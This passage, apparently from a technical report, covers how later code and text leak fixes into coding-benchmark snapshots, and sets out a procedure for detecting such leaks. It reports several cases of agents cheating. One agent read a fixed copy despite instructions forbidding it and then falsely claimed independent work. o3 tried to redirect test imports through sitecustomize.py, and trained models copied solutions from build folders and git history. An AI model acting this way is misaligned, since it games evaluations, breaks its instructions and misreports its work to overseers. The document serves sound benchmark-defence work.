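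Two older studies that Modrzejewski and colleagues cite report quite different rates. Abebe and colleagues found that most release notes list between 6% and 26% of the issues that a release addressed, which suggests that release notes leave out many fixes. Their measure is closer to repair tasks, which usually start from an issue. Du and Ma found that the changelogs of 45 Python packages mentioned 291 of 405 changes that could break users' code. The rates are hard to compare because the studies count different things, and a task maker can't assume from any of these studies that a particular changelog is harmless.

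### Reference documentation

Reference documentation describes each function, class and setting. It is usually in a `docs` folder, in docstrings (descriptions inside the code), or in both, since many projects generate their web pages from docstrings. The developer who adds a parameter normally documents it in the same pull request, but other people may add examples or clarifications months later.

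Many projects mark when something appeared or changed. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Core metadata specifications* uses all the common types of marker. One field is marked "New in version 2.4", another has a note beginning "Changed in version 2.1", and the `License` field is marked "Deprecated since version 2.4: in favour of License-Expression". Each marker is next to the item it describes, so an agent that finds one gets the name, location and version together.

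In a snapshot, such a marker is most revealing when the code doesn't match it. Version 2.4.0.dev0 of tabread can legitimately contain notes about other features new in 2.4, because developers add them as they work towards the release. But if the documentation describes `keep_empty` and the function doesn't accept it, an agent can infer that someone has removed the parameter or not yet added it. Even an agent that wasn't looking for a leak could notice this while reading about the function.

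Documentation usually gives more detail than a changelog. Besides the name, it may give the default value, the accepted types, the errors a function raises and a worked example. Hidden tests often check these details.

Benchmarks that use such texts as the task description give some idea of how much an agent can do with them. In *SWE-EVO* (2025), the agent gets a project's release notes and has to update the code from one release to the next. The notes often refer to pull requests and issues, and the benchmark adds their full text to the prompt.

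Jiang and colleagues had people check 238 Doc2Feat-Bench tasks, and 77 had unclear descriptions. In 42.9% of the 77, the only documentation was a brief changelog entry. One such entry lists support for setting `n_clusters` to `None` in scikit-learn's `Birch` class but doesn't mention that this setting should skip a later clustering step, which the agent also needs to know. Still, in a repair task the agent has the bug report as well, and a short entry can supply the name that the report lacks.

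Agents often fail even with proper documentation. The best combination of model and agent software solved 37.72% of the 114 tasks that passed the human check. These tasks are harder than typical repair tasks, averaging 179 changed lines against 14 in SWE-bench Verified, so the result probably understates how much documentation would help with a small fix.

### Deprecation notices

A deprecation notice warns users to stop using a function, class or option, and often recommends a replacement. Developers put these notices in changelogs, in documentation and in the code, which prints a warning when someone uses the deprecated feature. They normally add the notices once the replacement exists.

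Deprecation notices can reveal the fix in snapshots made from newer code. Suppose developers fix a bug by writing a better function and marking the old one as deprecated. If a task maker deletes the new function but overlooks the warning in the old one, the snapshot still contains an instruction to use the missing function, and an agent can read the function's name there.

*Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, September 2026) provides the best evidence on how developers word deprecation notices. (An API is the set of functions and classes that a library offers to other programs.) He and Xiao first drew five random releases from each of 33 popular libraries and read the changelogs. Only 38 of the 165 releases had a section on deprecations.

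They then collected the words that signalled a deprecation anywhere in these changelogs and shortened them to stems, so that "deprecat" covers both "deprecated" and "deprecation". These were the most common:

| Stem | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| deprecat | 211 |
| mov (as in "moved", but also part of "removed") | 156 |
| instead | 96 |
| replac | 27 |
| privat | 24 |
| in favo | 22 |
| renam | 14 |

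With eight rarer stems, the list covered 99.46% of the relevant entries in the sample. Of the 165 releases, 38 had a section headed "Deprecations", so a reviewer who reads only those sections would have nothing to read in most releases and could miss notices elsewhere. Some of the other 127 releases may have had no deprecations.

For the main part of the study, He and Xiao collected 830 cases in which a changelog names both the old item and its replacement. The replacement was in the same module for 79.9% of methods (functions that belong to a class), 55.6% of other functions and 39.1% of classes. Most replacements also took the same parameters as the old item, including 71.2% of the methods that He and Xiao could compare. So an agent that finds a notice about a method has the new name, a good guess at its location and often its parameters.

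In 56.4% of the cases, the old code was still in the release that announced its deprecation, so it could contain a warning too. In the rest, the code had already been removed, so a reviewer would have to look for the notice in the changelog or documentation.

These results don't show how often deprecation notices name a replacement, because He and Xiao kept only entries that did. They also don't show how often a bug fix involves a deprecation. Probably only a small minority of repair tasks do, but in those the notice can be decisive. According to OpenAI, the developers in the scikit-learn task settled the wording of the required warning in a pull request discussion that the agent can't see.

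### Comments and docstrings

Developers write comments while they fix a bug, often because a reviewer asks why the code does something odd. Other developers add more when they come across the same code later. A comment may cite an issue ("see #418"), explain a special case or warn against undoing the fix.

Comments are valuable largely because they are usually right next to the code they describe. OpenAI shows a task from the astronomy library Astropy in which a comment about how the program treats structured arrays is directly above the condition that the gold patch deletes. That comment predates the fix, so it isn't a leak, but a later comment in the same position would reveal the fix's location to within a few lines.

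An issue number can be useful even without an explanation. The highest number in tabread at the base commit is #415, so a comment that cites #418 must have been added later. An agent without web access can't look up the pull request, but it can see which code someone connected with it. However, a comment such as "remove this workaround once #412 is fixed" could predate the fix.

Docstrings can reveal more, since they describe what a function should do. If a task maker restores only a function's faulty lines, the docstring may still describe the corrected behaviour, perhaps including the new parameters and their defaults. *FeatureBench* uses such text as a specification, and where the original code has too little documentation, a language model writes the missing docstring for the task prompt.

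### Version numbers and package records

A project usually stores its version number in a constant in the code, its packaging configuration or both. Maintainers change it at a release and often change it again right afterwards, to a development version such as 2.4.0.dev0. A reader can't tell from the number alone where a bug is or how to fix it.

A version number can still help a model use what it learned in training. In the Django task, GPT-5.2 identified the snapshot as a development version of 4.1 and inferred that it might predate `edit_only`. The version number was correct for the base commit, so it did not come from a later one, but the model used it to match the snapshot to release notes it recalled. A version number that is too new could do the same, or could lead an agent to suspect that someone had removed the fix from a finished release.

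Installed Python packages come with the same kind of metadata file as source archives. The Python Packaging User Guide requires only the metadata format version and the package's name and version in this file. It advises against putting a whole instruction manual in the optional description, but notes that authors commonly reuse their README there.

Some Python projects include the changelog as well as the README in their package description. The documentation for Setuptools, a widely used tool for building Python packages, has a sample configuration that combines the README, changelog and licence into one description and reads the version number from a constant in the code. Apache's asfquart project builds its description from the same three kinds of file. According to its page on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, hatch-fancy-pypi-readme can add just the changelog section for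 the latest release.

A task maker who deletes CHANGELOG.md may leave a copy in the package metadata. Like a leftover compiled file, the metadata can also be newer than the source files if someone installs tabread 2.4.0 and then restores the base commit without reinstalling the package.

Another record can contain a commit identifier, the long code that git uses to label a commit. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Recording the Direct URL Origin of installed distributions* sets out when this happens:

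- If someone installs a package straight from a repository's address, the installer has to create a file called `direct_url.json`, which records the commit.
- If someone installs from a local folder, the installer creates the file but must not add git information, even if the folder is a git repository.
- If someone asks for a package by name, with or without a version, the installer must not create the file.

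The example in *Direct URLs*, by PyPA, the group that maintains Python's main packaging tools, contains both the full commit identifier and the version that the user requested. An agent with git history or web access can use the identifier of a fix commit to fetch the code, but without either it learns only that the commit exists. In a PHP task in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, a configuration file outside the project listed the identifier of the fix, the address of the issue and the path to a copy of the gold patch. The agent's repair was identical to the developers'.

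Linux distributions keep similar records for system packages. The Debian changelog for hatch-fancy-pypi-readme (Röhling, 2024) records when Debian adopted version 24.1.0, and an earlier entry cites the Debian bug report that it closes. Such a file can date a system package precisely, but it rarely describes a fix in detail unless the packager has added a patch and explained it there.

### How often these texts leak a fix

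No published study seems to have counted how many snapshots reveal a fix through changelogs, documentation, deprecation notices or comments. The studies of release notes measure what developers write, but that count also depends on how task makers prepare the files.

The nearest count comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which found solution leakage in the descriptions of 22 tasks, repaired 18 of them and discarded 4. Some descriptions covered the reference patch file by file, and others included expected values copied from the tests. On the five-level scale, these leaks are at the level of names or close to the level of code. The count can't serve as an estimate for snapshots, because task descriptions are written on purpose to explain the task, whereas later text is in a snapshot by accident.

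*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* reports a rate of about 5% for file-permission problems across its 112 bugs, including cases like the PHP one. In that case, a setup mistake let an agent read files that belonged to the benchmark. A count for project text would require comparing each snapshot with its base commit and checking whether any newer text bears on the gold patch or the hidden tests.

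## Later copies of the project among installed packages and tools

A task image can contain the repaired code even when the repository snapshot matches its base commit exactly. The image may include an installed copy of the project, as a package, a build product or part of another program. If that copy dates from after the fix, it usually reveals more than a changelog or comment, because an agent can read the repair.

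### How a newer copy gets into the image

The table shows where copies of tabread could be in a task image built in June 2026 for the base commit of 3 March 2025.

| Place | How the copy gets there | Likely version |
|---|---|---|
| Installed packages | Another package requires tabread | The newest one on the day of the build |
| `.tox` or another test environment | A test tool installs the project before the task maker restores the old files | The version of the source files at that moment |
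| `build/lib` | Building the project copies its code there | The same, or the base version with the gold patch |
| Archives and download caches | Package managers keep files they have built or downloaded | Any version that someone installed during setup |
| Another package's folder | The developers of that package bundle tabread with it | The version they last copied |
| System programs | The base image includes a compiled version | The version the Linux distribution chose |

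The first route can bring in a later copy even when the task maker is careful. Suppose the image needs a test tool called tablecheck (also invented), which uses tabread and requires version 2.4.0 or later. The snapshot's version is 2.4.0.dev0. Python's version rules place a development version before its release, so the snapshot doesn't meet the requirement. pip, Python's standard package installer, then downloads a released version of tabread that includes `keep_empty`. The task maker could prevent this by limiting packages to those published by the cut-off date.

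Validation catches the problem if the hidden tests import the downloaded copy, because they then pass without the gold patch and the pipeline rejects the task. If the tests import the snapshot instead, for instance because they run inside its folder, the task passes validation and the newer copy stays in the image.

Validation can itself create the leak. To confirm that the tests pass on the repaired project, a pipeline has to apply the gold patch and often build the project too. *MiMo-V2.6* warns that a build with the patch applied can leave artifacts that reveal the solution. A patched copy left this way has the base commit's version number, so a reviewer who checks only version metadata would miss it.

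A compiled system program reveals less code than a Python package, but an agent can run it and compare its output with the snapshot's. For example, an agent could do this with a copy of jq, a command-line tool for JSON data, that was built after the bug in the task was fixed. On the five-level scale, such a program reveals behaviour, and its help text may also reveal names.

### Environments shared between versions

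Installing a project's dependencies is slow and often fails, so some pipelines reuse an environment that already works. *MEnvAgent* describes such a system:

1. The system keeps a pool of environments from earlier tasks.
2. For a new task, it looks for environments made for the same version of the project. If there are none, it considers all environments from the same repository.
3. It picks one that is newer than the snapshot but as close to it in time as possible, on the reasoning that newer environments usually support older dependencies.
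4. It runs the new task's tests there. If they fail because something is missing, an agent writes a few extra installation commands.

The third step is a reasonable way to get old code running, but it deliberately selects packages that may be later than the snapshot. The fourth step can add more of them. In an example from the home automation project Home Assistant, the tests needed a package called pyrainbird, and the agent ran `pip install pyrainbird` without naming a version. A recent version of pyrainbird may be harmless because it is a separate project. But if the missing package depended on the project under repair, the same command would install a newer copy of that project.

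Whether a later copy of the project remains depends on how the earlier task installed it. In development mode, Python stores only a link to the source folder, so replacing the files in that folder also replaces the code that Python imports. An ordinary installation puts a separate copy among the installed packages, which remains there when the pipeline replaces the source folder with an older snapshot.

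In a trial in *MEnvAgent* on Python projects with ten tasks each, 39% of tasks succeeded in a reused environment. Compared with building everything from scratch, reuse cut the average time per task from 4,283 to 2,314 seconds and raised the share of tasks with a working environment from 40.5% to 59%. *MEnvAgent* measures whether reused environments work but not whether they contain newer copies of the project, so the risk of leakage by this route is inferred from the design.

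### A copy of requests inside pip

Developers sometimes copy another project's code into their own package, a practice called vendoring. For example, pip bundles requests, a popular library for fetching web pages and one of the twelve projects in SWE-bench. pip's *Vendoring Policy* explains that if pip relied on a separately installed library, a missing or incompatible version would stop pip from working, and users could not then use pip to fix the problem.

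Pip's policy is that its bundled libraries must be copies of versions released on PyPI, and its developers may change them only as far as bundling requires. They changed how the requests library imports its dependencies and stopped it from loading two optional packages. The rest of the library's code should therefore match the public release, including any bug fixes and the comments that explain them.

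The bundled copy is as recent as pip itself. According to the policy, pip needs a fairly recent version of requests, and its release notes show that a 2026 release moved the copy to requests 2.33.1. If a repair task uses a requests bug fixed in 2020 and its image is built with that pip release, an agent can open `pip/_vendor/requests` and read code six years newer than the snapshot.

A task maker could easily overlook this copy, because the usual list of installed packages shows pip but not the libraries inside it. Their versions are in a separate file, `pip/_vendor/vendor.txt`. There may also be several copies, because Python installs pip by default, and so do its tools for creating virtual environments, which are folders with their own sets of packages. The task maker can't simply delete the `pip/_vendor` folder, because pip needs it to run.

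Other projects have the same problem. Debian lists 19 bundled packages in the source code of pip 25.3, including urllib3, packaging, Pygments and rich. A task made from any of these needs the same check. Setuptools is a partial exception. pip includes only its `pkg_resources` component, which pip's developers don't upgrade with the rest, so that copy may well be older than the snapshot.

### The Endor Labs audit

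*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes in detail how an agent used an installed copy. Endor Labs, which sells software security products, published the account in a June 2026 audit. The company runs a leaderboard on which coding agents work on projects with known vulnerabilities. An agent's FuncPass score reflects whether its code works, and its SecPass score whether the code is also secure.

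The instructions prohibited agents from reading git history to find fixes, searching the web for the project's code, downloading its repository, or using "any other method of recovering an existing fix rather than writing your own".

One task came from Mako, a Python library that generates text from templates. The agent had to write a function that reads Mako's tags and withstands inputs designed to make its search pattern extremely slow. The project folder contained a `.tox` folder, where the test tool tox keeps its virtual environments. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, imported Mako's lexer module from that folder and printed the file's path. It then had Python display the source code of `match_tag_start`, the function it was supposed to write.

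The agent copied this code verbatim into the snapshot, including a comment that read "identified in #366". It wrote that the installed copy confirmed an implementation it had already worked out independently. Compagna found no earlier draft or hypothesis in the trajectory to support this claim.

Compagna doesn't explain how the fixed code got into the `.tox` folder. The most likely explanation is that someone ran tox, which normally installs the project it tests, while the source files contained the fix. The task maker would then have restored the vulnerable code without deleting the test environment.

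Across the leaderboard, the audit confirmed 182 cases of what Endor Labs counts as cheating. In 137 of them, the model reproduced a fix it remembered from training, and in 6 it used a copy in its workspace, as in the Mako case. The other 39 seem to involve looking up fixes in git history or on the web. These totals may not be exact, since the counts for each agent add up to 202, and Compagna doesn't explain the difference.

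In one example of recall, a model patching a file-handling package for the website system Plone repeated comments from the developers' fix about which file types a browser may display and which it must download. The task description included none of this. In other runs, models reproduced comments hundreds of characters long, or cited the official number of a vulnerability that nobody had mentioned to them.

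An agent that had read an installed copy could produce the same text as one working from recall, so the split between 137 and 6 depends on how well the auditors traced what each agent had read. If they missed that an agent had opened a copy, they would have counted its text as recall. The 6 also includes only runs in which an agent used a copy. It doesn't measure how many task images contained one, because other agents may never have looked.

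Endor Labs revised its scores after the audit. These are the changes for the four newest combinations of coding tool and model, in percent:

| Tool and model | FuncPass before | FuncPass after | SecPass before | SecPass after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.5 | 79.3 | 16.9 | 17.9 |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 16.3 | 14.0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 73.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
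| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.9 | 75.4 | 24.7 | 20.7 |

Without the revisions, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.8 would have entered the leaderboard in first place for security, ahead of Cursor with GPT-5.5 at 23.5%. After the audit, Cursor with GPT-5.5 was at 24.0% and kept its lead.

Endor Labs discounted recalled fixes as well as copied ones, and changed how it scores security tests at the same time, so these drops can't be attributed to installed copies alone. The old scoring method allowed a certain number of failed tests. In a task from the imaging library Pillow, the allowance was three, so the agent passed with two failures, even though one of them was the only test for the vulnerability. Discounting cheating can't raise a score, so the new scoring presumably explains why OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 gained 4.5 points in SecPass.

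Compagna attributes most of the overall change to cheating that the earlier checks missed. Given the counts, nearly all of that cheating must be recall, and leftover copies can explain only a small part of it.

Endor Labs has a commercial interest in the audit's main message, that agents write working code much more often than secure code. The Mako case doesn't depend on that message, and Compagna names the file, the function and the commands, so anyone with the task image could check whether the copy is there.

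### Copying during training

Installed copies appear to have had a much larger effect in the training runs behind *Maco-RL*, a November 2026 report by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei. Their model trained on several kinds of task at once, including CodeWorld, in which the agent has to add features to a project from a written specification. In an early run, the model exploited existing copies of the solution in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories and 42.84% of those that earned a reward.

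Copying was therefore about three and a half times as common among rewarded attempts as among all attempts. The tasks were also hard, and another model used to screen them failed all eight attempts on about 83% of them. Training reinforces copying most strongly on tasks like these.

In CodeWorld, the model copied code from the build folder `build/lib`. In FeatureBench, it recovered the missing code from a second source directory next to the project, then fixed the import errors this caused. In a Django task from SWE-bench, it took the fix from git history. The researchers also found that models recovered code from wheels, which are ready-to-install archives of Python packages, and from the caches of Conda, a package manager.

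CodeWorld's tasks are particularly exposed to copying because the researchers adapted the method of *FeatureBench*, which deletes a working feature from a widely used Python package for the agent to rebuild. Any untouched copy of the package that includes the feature contains the answer, even if it is older than the snapshot. In an ordinary repair task, only copies that already include the fix contain the answer. The 12.33% is therefore a poor guide to how often agents copy in repair tasks, although it shows how common copying can be when copies are easy to find.

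Afterwards, the team removed parallel source directories and git history that exposed fixes, along with the build artifacts and installed copies. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring, so an agent could not pass by changing the tests.

### Newer versions that agents install themselves

An agent with internet access can itself install a later copy of the project. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a review of its past agent evaluations. CAISI had built a tool that uses language models to search transcripts for cheating, and people checked each successful case the tool reported.

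CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access so agents could install the packages they needed. Its review covered one attempt by each of five models at each of 498 tasks. OpenAI's o3 solved 2 of these tasks after finding and reading a newer version of the project's code. CAISI found no such case for the other four models (GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528).

One of o3's routes was to install the latest version of the library with pip and read its source. Another was to download the code directly from GitHub. CAISI's examples don't show which route led to each of the two solutions.

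o3 also tried something more ambitious, which was to make the tests import a newer installed version in place of the code it was supposed to fix. One way was to add a file called `sitecustomize.py`, which Python runs automatically when it starts and which can change where Python looks for packages. If this had worked, the tests would have run against the developers' repaired code while the snapshot remained broken. CAISI reports that the approach never succeeded.

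Two in 498 is a low rate, but the models were released in 2025 or earlier and the tool may have missed cases. The count also includes only successful solutions, and CAISI found that attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes. The result is weak evidence of how current models would behave in an image that already contains a newer copy, since o3 first had to think of fetching one.

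CAISI has since moved its coding evaluations fully offline. That blocks access through pip and GitHub but doesn't affect copies already in the image. CAISI separately recommends removing from the task environment any files that leak solutions.

### Installed copies and ordinary dependencies

Agents often have good reason to read installed packages. If tabread uses another library to detect a file's character encoding, a developer fixing tabread might open that library to see what it returns. The agent may do the same, even if the library is newer than the base commit, as long as nothing in it bears on the fix.

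Gui makes a similar distinction in the study of nine models. In one task, the configuration script for FFmpeg, a video-processing program, could not link to the libdirac library. Every model inspected the packages on the system, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering because someone fixing a build failure needs to know what is installed. In a Linux task, by contrast, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash raised the possibility that the system had cached Debian's kernel source packages, then searched system folders for the name of a function from the code it was supposed to fix. The two cases involve similar commands, so a reviewer has to look at what the agent was trying to find.

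A task maker needs to know only whether a file contains code from the project under repair and, if so, whether that code is later than the snapshot, not the agent's purpose. The package name isn't enough to determine this. For example, the copy of requests inside a recent pip may contain the fix in a task made from requests, but in a task made from pip, the copy of requests is an ordinary dependency that the agent may need to read.

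Some packages are harder to classify:

- An older release of tabread, such as 2.3, is a copy of the project but not later material. Comparing it with the snapshot is a normal way to find out when a bug appeared.
- A renamed fork of tabread may contain the same repair under another package name.
- A newer package that merely uses tabread may call `tabread.read(path, keep_empty=True)`. It contains none of tabread's code, but that one line reveals the name that the hidden test needs.

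The last of these is an ordinary dependency, but it contains later material. A task maker who removes only copies of tabread would leave it in place.

Task instructions can tell agents which code they may read. CAISI found some of its own rules too broad. In a benchmark on exploiting known vulnerabilities, it had forbidden agents to look up additional details, but it thought they could reasonably download and inspect the target's source code, as human researchers often do. It rewrote the rule to allow this and to ban published analyses and exploits. A rule for repair tasks could let agents read any dependency but no other copy of the project. Such a rule makes violations easier to judge but doesn't reliably prevent them. The Mako agent read the fixed copy even though its instructions prohibited recovering an existing fix by any method.

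## Checking the files of a snapshot for later material

Later material usually contains something that did not exist at the base commit, such as a date, an issue number or the name of a new parameter. A script can search for these, but it can't judge whether a passage would help an agent, so a person or a language model has to read the results. The script needs the base commit, the fix commit and the project's list of issues but, unlike a trial run, it doesn't need an agent.

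### The procedure

```text
base     = fresh checkout of the base commit
fixed    = base with the gold patch and hidden tests applied
cutoff   = date of the base commit (for the earliest fix on any branch)
release  = version that the base commit was leading up to
highest  = highest issue or pull request number at the cutoff
new      = names_in_code(fixed) - names_in_code(base)

for each file in the snapshot:
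    if base has no such file:                   report "extra file"
    else if the contents differ:                report "changed lines"

for each line of text in the snapshot and in the package records:
    if it is a heading dated after cutoff:      report "date"
    if it has a version marker above release:   report "version"
    if it has an issue number above highest,
       or the number of the fix itself:         report "issue number"
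    if it contains a name in new:               report "name"

for each copy of the project elsewhere in the image:
    report its path, its version and any names in new
    compare its code with base and with fixed
```

Each `report` adds an entry to a list for review and changes nothing in the snapshot.

A file that is identical to its version in the correct base commit can't contain material from after that commit. The text searches still have to cover such files, because the task maker may have chosen the wrong base commit. The searches also cover package records, which often have no counterpart in the base commit.

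The script should run outside the task image, on an exported copy of its files, because programs inside the image can distort the results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents carry out 20 requests in a row on the same project. A language model had repaired 167 environments that failed validation. Cuadron and Gupta audited the repaired images and found test hooks that turned passes into failures, wrappers around a git command that treated the gold patch as a special case, and identifiers of hidden tests stored in the image. Validation missed these problems because it ran inside the same images. Cuadron and Gupta dropped the 32 environments that the audit flagged, and they now run the agent and the grader in separate containers.

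### Comparing files with the base commit

Comparing the files is the most exact check. Cuadron and Gupta's script requires the working files to match the base commit byte for byte. *SWE-Time* (2026), a benchmark on tracing changes through a project's history, checks the files the agent sees against a recorded digest, a short code computed from file contents.

The script should go through the folders itself rather than rely on `git status`, which by default leaves out ignored files. Projects usually configure git to ignore build folders, caches and test environments, and copies of the fix tend to remain there, as in the `.tox` folder in the Mako task.

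Some extra files are legitimate, such as a submodule that a test may need or data that the project generates during setup. Cuadron and Gupta keep such files and declare them in a protected list, so any file that is in neither the base commit nor the list is easy to spot. Files can also differ for trivial reasons, such as git converting line endings during checkout. Comparing against a fresh checkout made with the same settings avoids most of these differences.

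For a snapshot made from a newer version, as in PR Mirror, the comparison lists everything that has changed since the base commit, which may be thousands of lines, nearly all unrelated to the fix. It still helps because the text searches can then focus on the changed lines. A task made by deleting a feature has no matching commit, so the name search becomes the main check.

### Dates, versions and issue numbers

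The script has to recognise several date formats in changelog headings, and some are ambiguous. If the heading for tabread 2.4.0 gives the date 2 April 2025 as 02/04/2025, a script that parses dates in the American order reads it as 4 February, before the cut-off, and misses the entry. The other headings usually resolve the ambiguity, because changelogs normally list releases in date order.

It makes more sense to flag only version markers above 2.4.0, the release the developers were working towards, than all those above the snapshot's exact version, 2.4.0.dev0. Because 2.4.0.dev0 counts as earlier than 2.4.0, a script that used it as the limit would flag every "New in 2.4" note, including notes about features already in the code on 3 March.

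The limit for issue numbers is the highest number used by the cut-off date, which is 415 in tabread. The script should search file names as well as text, since a news fragment called `418.feature.rst` may not repeat the number inside. It should also search for the number of the fix itself, even if that number is within the limit.

### Searching for names that only the fix introduces

The name search looks for words that the project's code did not contain before the fix. Let *N*(*X*) be the set of names in the code of a tree *X*, meaning its files, classes, functions, parameters and attributes. The names to search for are

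*L* = *N*(fixed tree) − *N*(base tree)

The fixed tree is the base commit with the gold patch and the hidden tests applied. The script searches the snapshot's documentation and comments, and the image's package records, for every name in *L*. For #418, *L* contains `keep_empty` and the names of any new tests. A match is strong evidence of a leak.

A leak check can borrow part of the method that Jiang and colleagues use to find missing names for Doc2Feat-Bench. They extract names at the base commit and again with both patches applied, and keep those that are new in both the source files and the test files. Their last step removes names that the documentation already mentions. A leak check should skip that step, because those are the names it is looking for. It should also extract names from the whole project, not only from the files that the patches change, as Jiang and colleagues do. Suppose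 a fix adds an `encoding` parameter to tabread's reader, and the writer, in another file, already has one. If the check compared only the changed files, it would treat `encoding` as new and flag every old sentence about the writer's parameter.

A difference over the whole project has the opposite weakness. It drops `encoding`, so the search misses a changelog line saying that the reader now accepts that parameter. One remedy is to record each parameter with its function and search for passages that mention both.

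Many fixes introduce no new names. The Django repair that replaces `$` with `\Z` changes only a pattern, so it helps to search for new patterns and error messages too. In the Birch entry from scikit-learn, the parameter `n_clusters` already existed and only the value `None` was new. A name search would miss a changelog line like this, but comparing the files with the right base commit would reveal it.

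Doc2Feat-Bench gives documentation changes to the agent on purpose, so Jiang and colleagues can't delete the informative parts. Instead, they use scripts to mask pull request numbers, web addresses and references to issue trackers, which they worry could lead a model to recall the original change or look it up online.

Masking the text alone may not be enough. According to the benchmark's dataset card, which still has the earlier name NoCode-bench, each record contains the masked documentation, the unmasked version, the address of the pull request and the gold patch. The task identifier usually ends in the pull request number. Copying the whole record into the image would make the masking pointless, and even a folder named after the task would usually reveal the number.

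Jiang and colleagues also compared their best model's successful patches on the full benchmark with the developers' patches. The average similarity was 0.48, which they take as a sign that models were not simply copying from memory. But some patches could have been copied even with this average, and a patch that takes only a parameter name from a leaked source may look quite different from the developers' patch.

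### Looking for installed copies

The script can start with the package manager's list, but that list omits bundled copies, leftover build folders and archives. The script should therefore search the whole file system for folders and archives with the project's name. It should also look for files that resemble the ones in the gold patch, in case someone renamed the package. It has to unpack archives before searching them for `keep_empty`, because a plain text search usually can't find the name in compressed data. A plain text search does work on compiled Python files, which normally store parameter names as readable text.

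Cuadron and Gupta check that Python's imports lead to the project folder and that the installed metadata gives the base version. They need the second check because the metadata in their source images listed a future version. The import check shows only which copy Python loads by default, so it would have passed in the Mako task, where the agent reached another copy by its path. They also remove stray copies of the project and check that the temporary folder is empty and the image's layers have plausible sizes.

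Version numbers don't reveal a patched copy left over from validation, so the script should compare the functions changed by the gold patch, as they appear in each copy, with both the base and the fixed code. This also works for fixes that add no new names.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to date the other packages. In PROBE, agents search 20 projects, as they stood on 1 January 2025, for bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. A script looks up PyPI's release date for every Python package in the image and lists the packages released after the cut-off. The researchers also run it on the build tools, because pip would otherwise download current versions each time it builds the project.

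For JavaScript projects, they rely on lockfiles, which record the exact package versions the project used at the time but don't cover the base image. In one case, a loosely specified version of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript, brought in newer Unicode tables and broke 32 tests of the PDF viewer pdf.js.

A list of release dates can be long, because many images contain newer packages unrelated to the fix. Searching those packages for the names in *L* shortens the list. The search would also find packages that only call `tabread.read` with `keep_empty`.

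### Running the checks on tabread

The table applies every check to three tabread snapshots. For the first, the task maker restored the correct base commit. For the second, #418 was split into two commits, with the text in the first, and the task maker mistook the state between them for the base. For the third, the task maker took the 2.4.0 release archive, kept its changelog and documentation, reverted the lines that make `keep_empty` work, and set the version in the source code back to 2.4.0.dev0. All three snapshots use the same image, in which installing the test tool tablecheck also installed a newer tabread, version 2.6.0.

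| Check | Correct base commit | State between the two commits | Edited 2.4.0 archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| File comparison | Nothing | Nothing | Changelog, documentation, code comment, metadata file |
| Dates | Nothing | Nothing | 2 April 2025, above the changelog entries |
| Versions above 2.4.0 | "Will be removed in 3.0" | "Will be removed in 3.0" | "Will be removed in 3.0" |
| Issue numbers | Nothing | #418 in the changelog | #418 in the changelog |
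| Names | Nothing | `keep_empty` in the changelog and documentation | `keep_empty` in the changelog, documentation and comment |
| Installed copies | tabread 2.6.0 | tabread 2.6.0 | tabread 2.6.0 |

The number #418, the date 2 April or the word `keep_empty` in a changelog entry is good evidence that the entry is later than the base commit. Nobody had used #418 before 10 March, 2 April is a month after the base commit, and no file in the correct snapshot contains `keep_empty`. The number 2.4 is not evidence, because it appears in all three snapshots and even the correct one can have a changelog section for 2.4.0.

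The version check produces only a false alarm here. It would have been more useful if the task maker had started from the newest tabread, whose documentation might contain notes about 2.5 and 2.6.

In the middle column, the file comparison finds nothing because it uses the wrong base commit, which matches the snapshot exactly and already contains the changelog line. The date check also finds nothing because it uses that commit's date, 10 March. By then #418 exists, so the highest permitted number is at least 418. The script reports #418 only because it also searches for the fix's own number.

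The name search still works with the wrong base commit because *N* includes only names from code, not from documentation or comments. The second commit adds the code for `keep_empty`, so the name is still new. If the script had counted every word in the base commit as a known name, `keep_empty` would not have been in *L*, and the search would have missed it.

In the earlier example of a fix copied to the 2.3 branch, the name search also catches the tutorial from 15 March. It does so even if the task maker took the cut-off date from the wrong branch, because the code on 2.3 doesn't have the parameter yet.

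### False alarms

Many false alarms come from text about future plans. Projects often announce removals several versions ahead in their deprecation notices, roadmaps may list features for releases that never happen, and support schedules contain future dates. A reviewer can dismiss most of these by finding the same line in the base commit, if the base commit is correct. The same check helps with the name search, since a developer may have suggested `keep_empty` in a comment months before anyone implemented it.

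Before deciding that a line is new, the reviewer should search the whole base commit, because someone may have moved the line from another file. Paina and colleagues apply a similar rule in PROBE. One of their agents checks whether each bug was already present in the snapshot, and it may call code absent only after searching the entire project. The agent doesn't count a match in a comment as evidence that the code existed, but a reviewer searching for leaks may be looking for such a comment.

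Issue numbers are hard to compare when a project has more than one series. Django keeps bug reports in Trac but takes pull requests on GitHub, and Kim and colleagues warn against comparing their numbers. Trac's numbers are much higher, so a limit based on Django's pull requests would flag many old tickets as later material. A number may also refer to another project's issue, or to something else entirely, such as the colour `#418` in a stylesheet. If a date and an issue number conflict, Kim and colleagues give more weight to the date.

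File modification times can mislead. Git doesn't store them, so a file last edited in 2020 can appear to date from the day the task maker built the image. Some packaging tools make files look too old by stamping every file with a fixed date from decades ago.

*BioStudyBench* (2026), a benchmark on biomedical studies, had a related problem. Its agents may search the literature only up to a cut-off date, but the databases gave papers the date 1 January 2026 when the exact day and month were missing. A paper from November would look ten months older than it was. The benchmark's tools recheck every date they receive, and none of the 8,071 records they returned had a date after the cut-off. This shows that the tools enforced the cut-off, but not that the recorded dates were correct.

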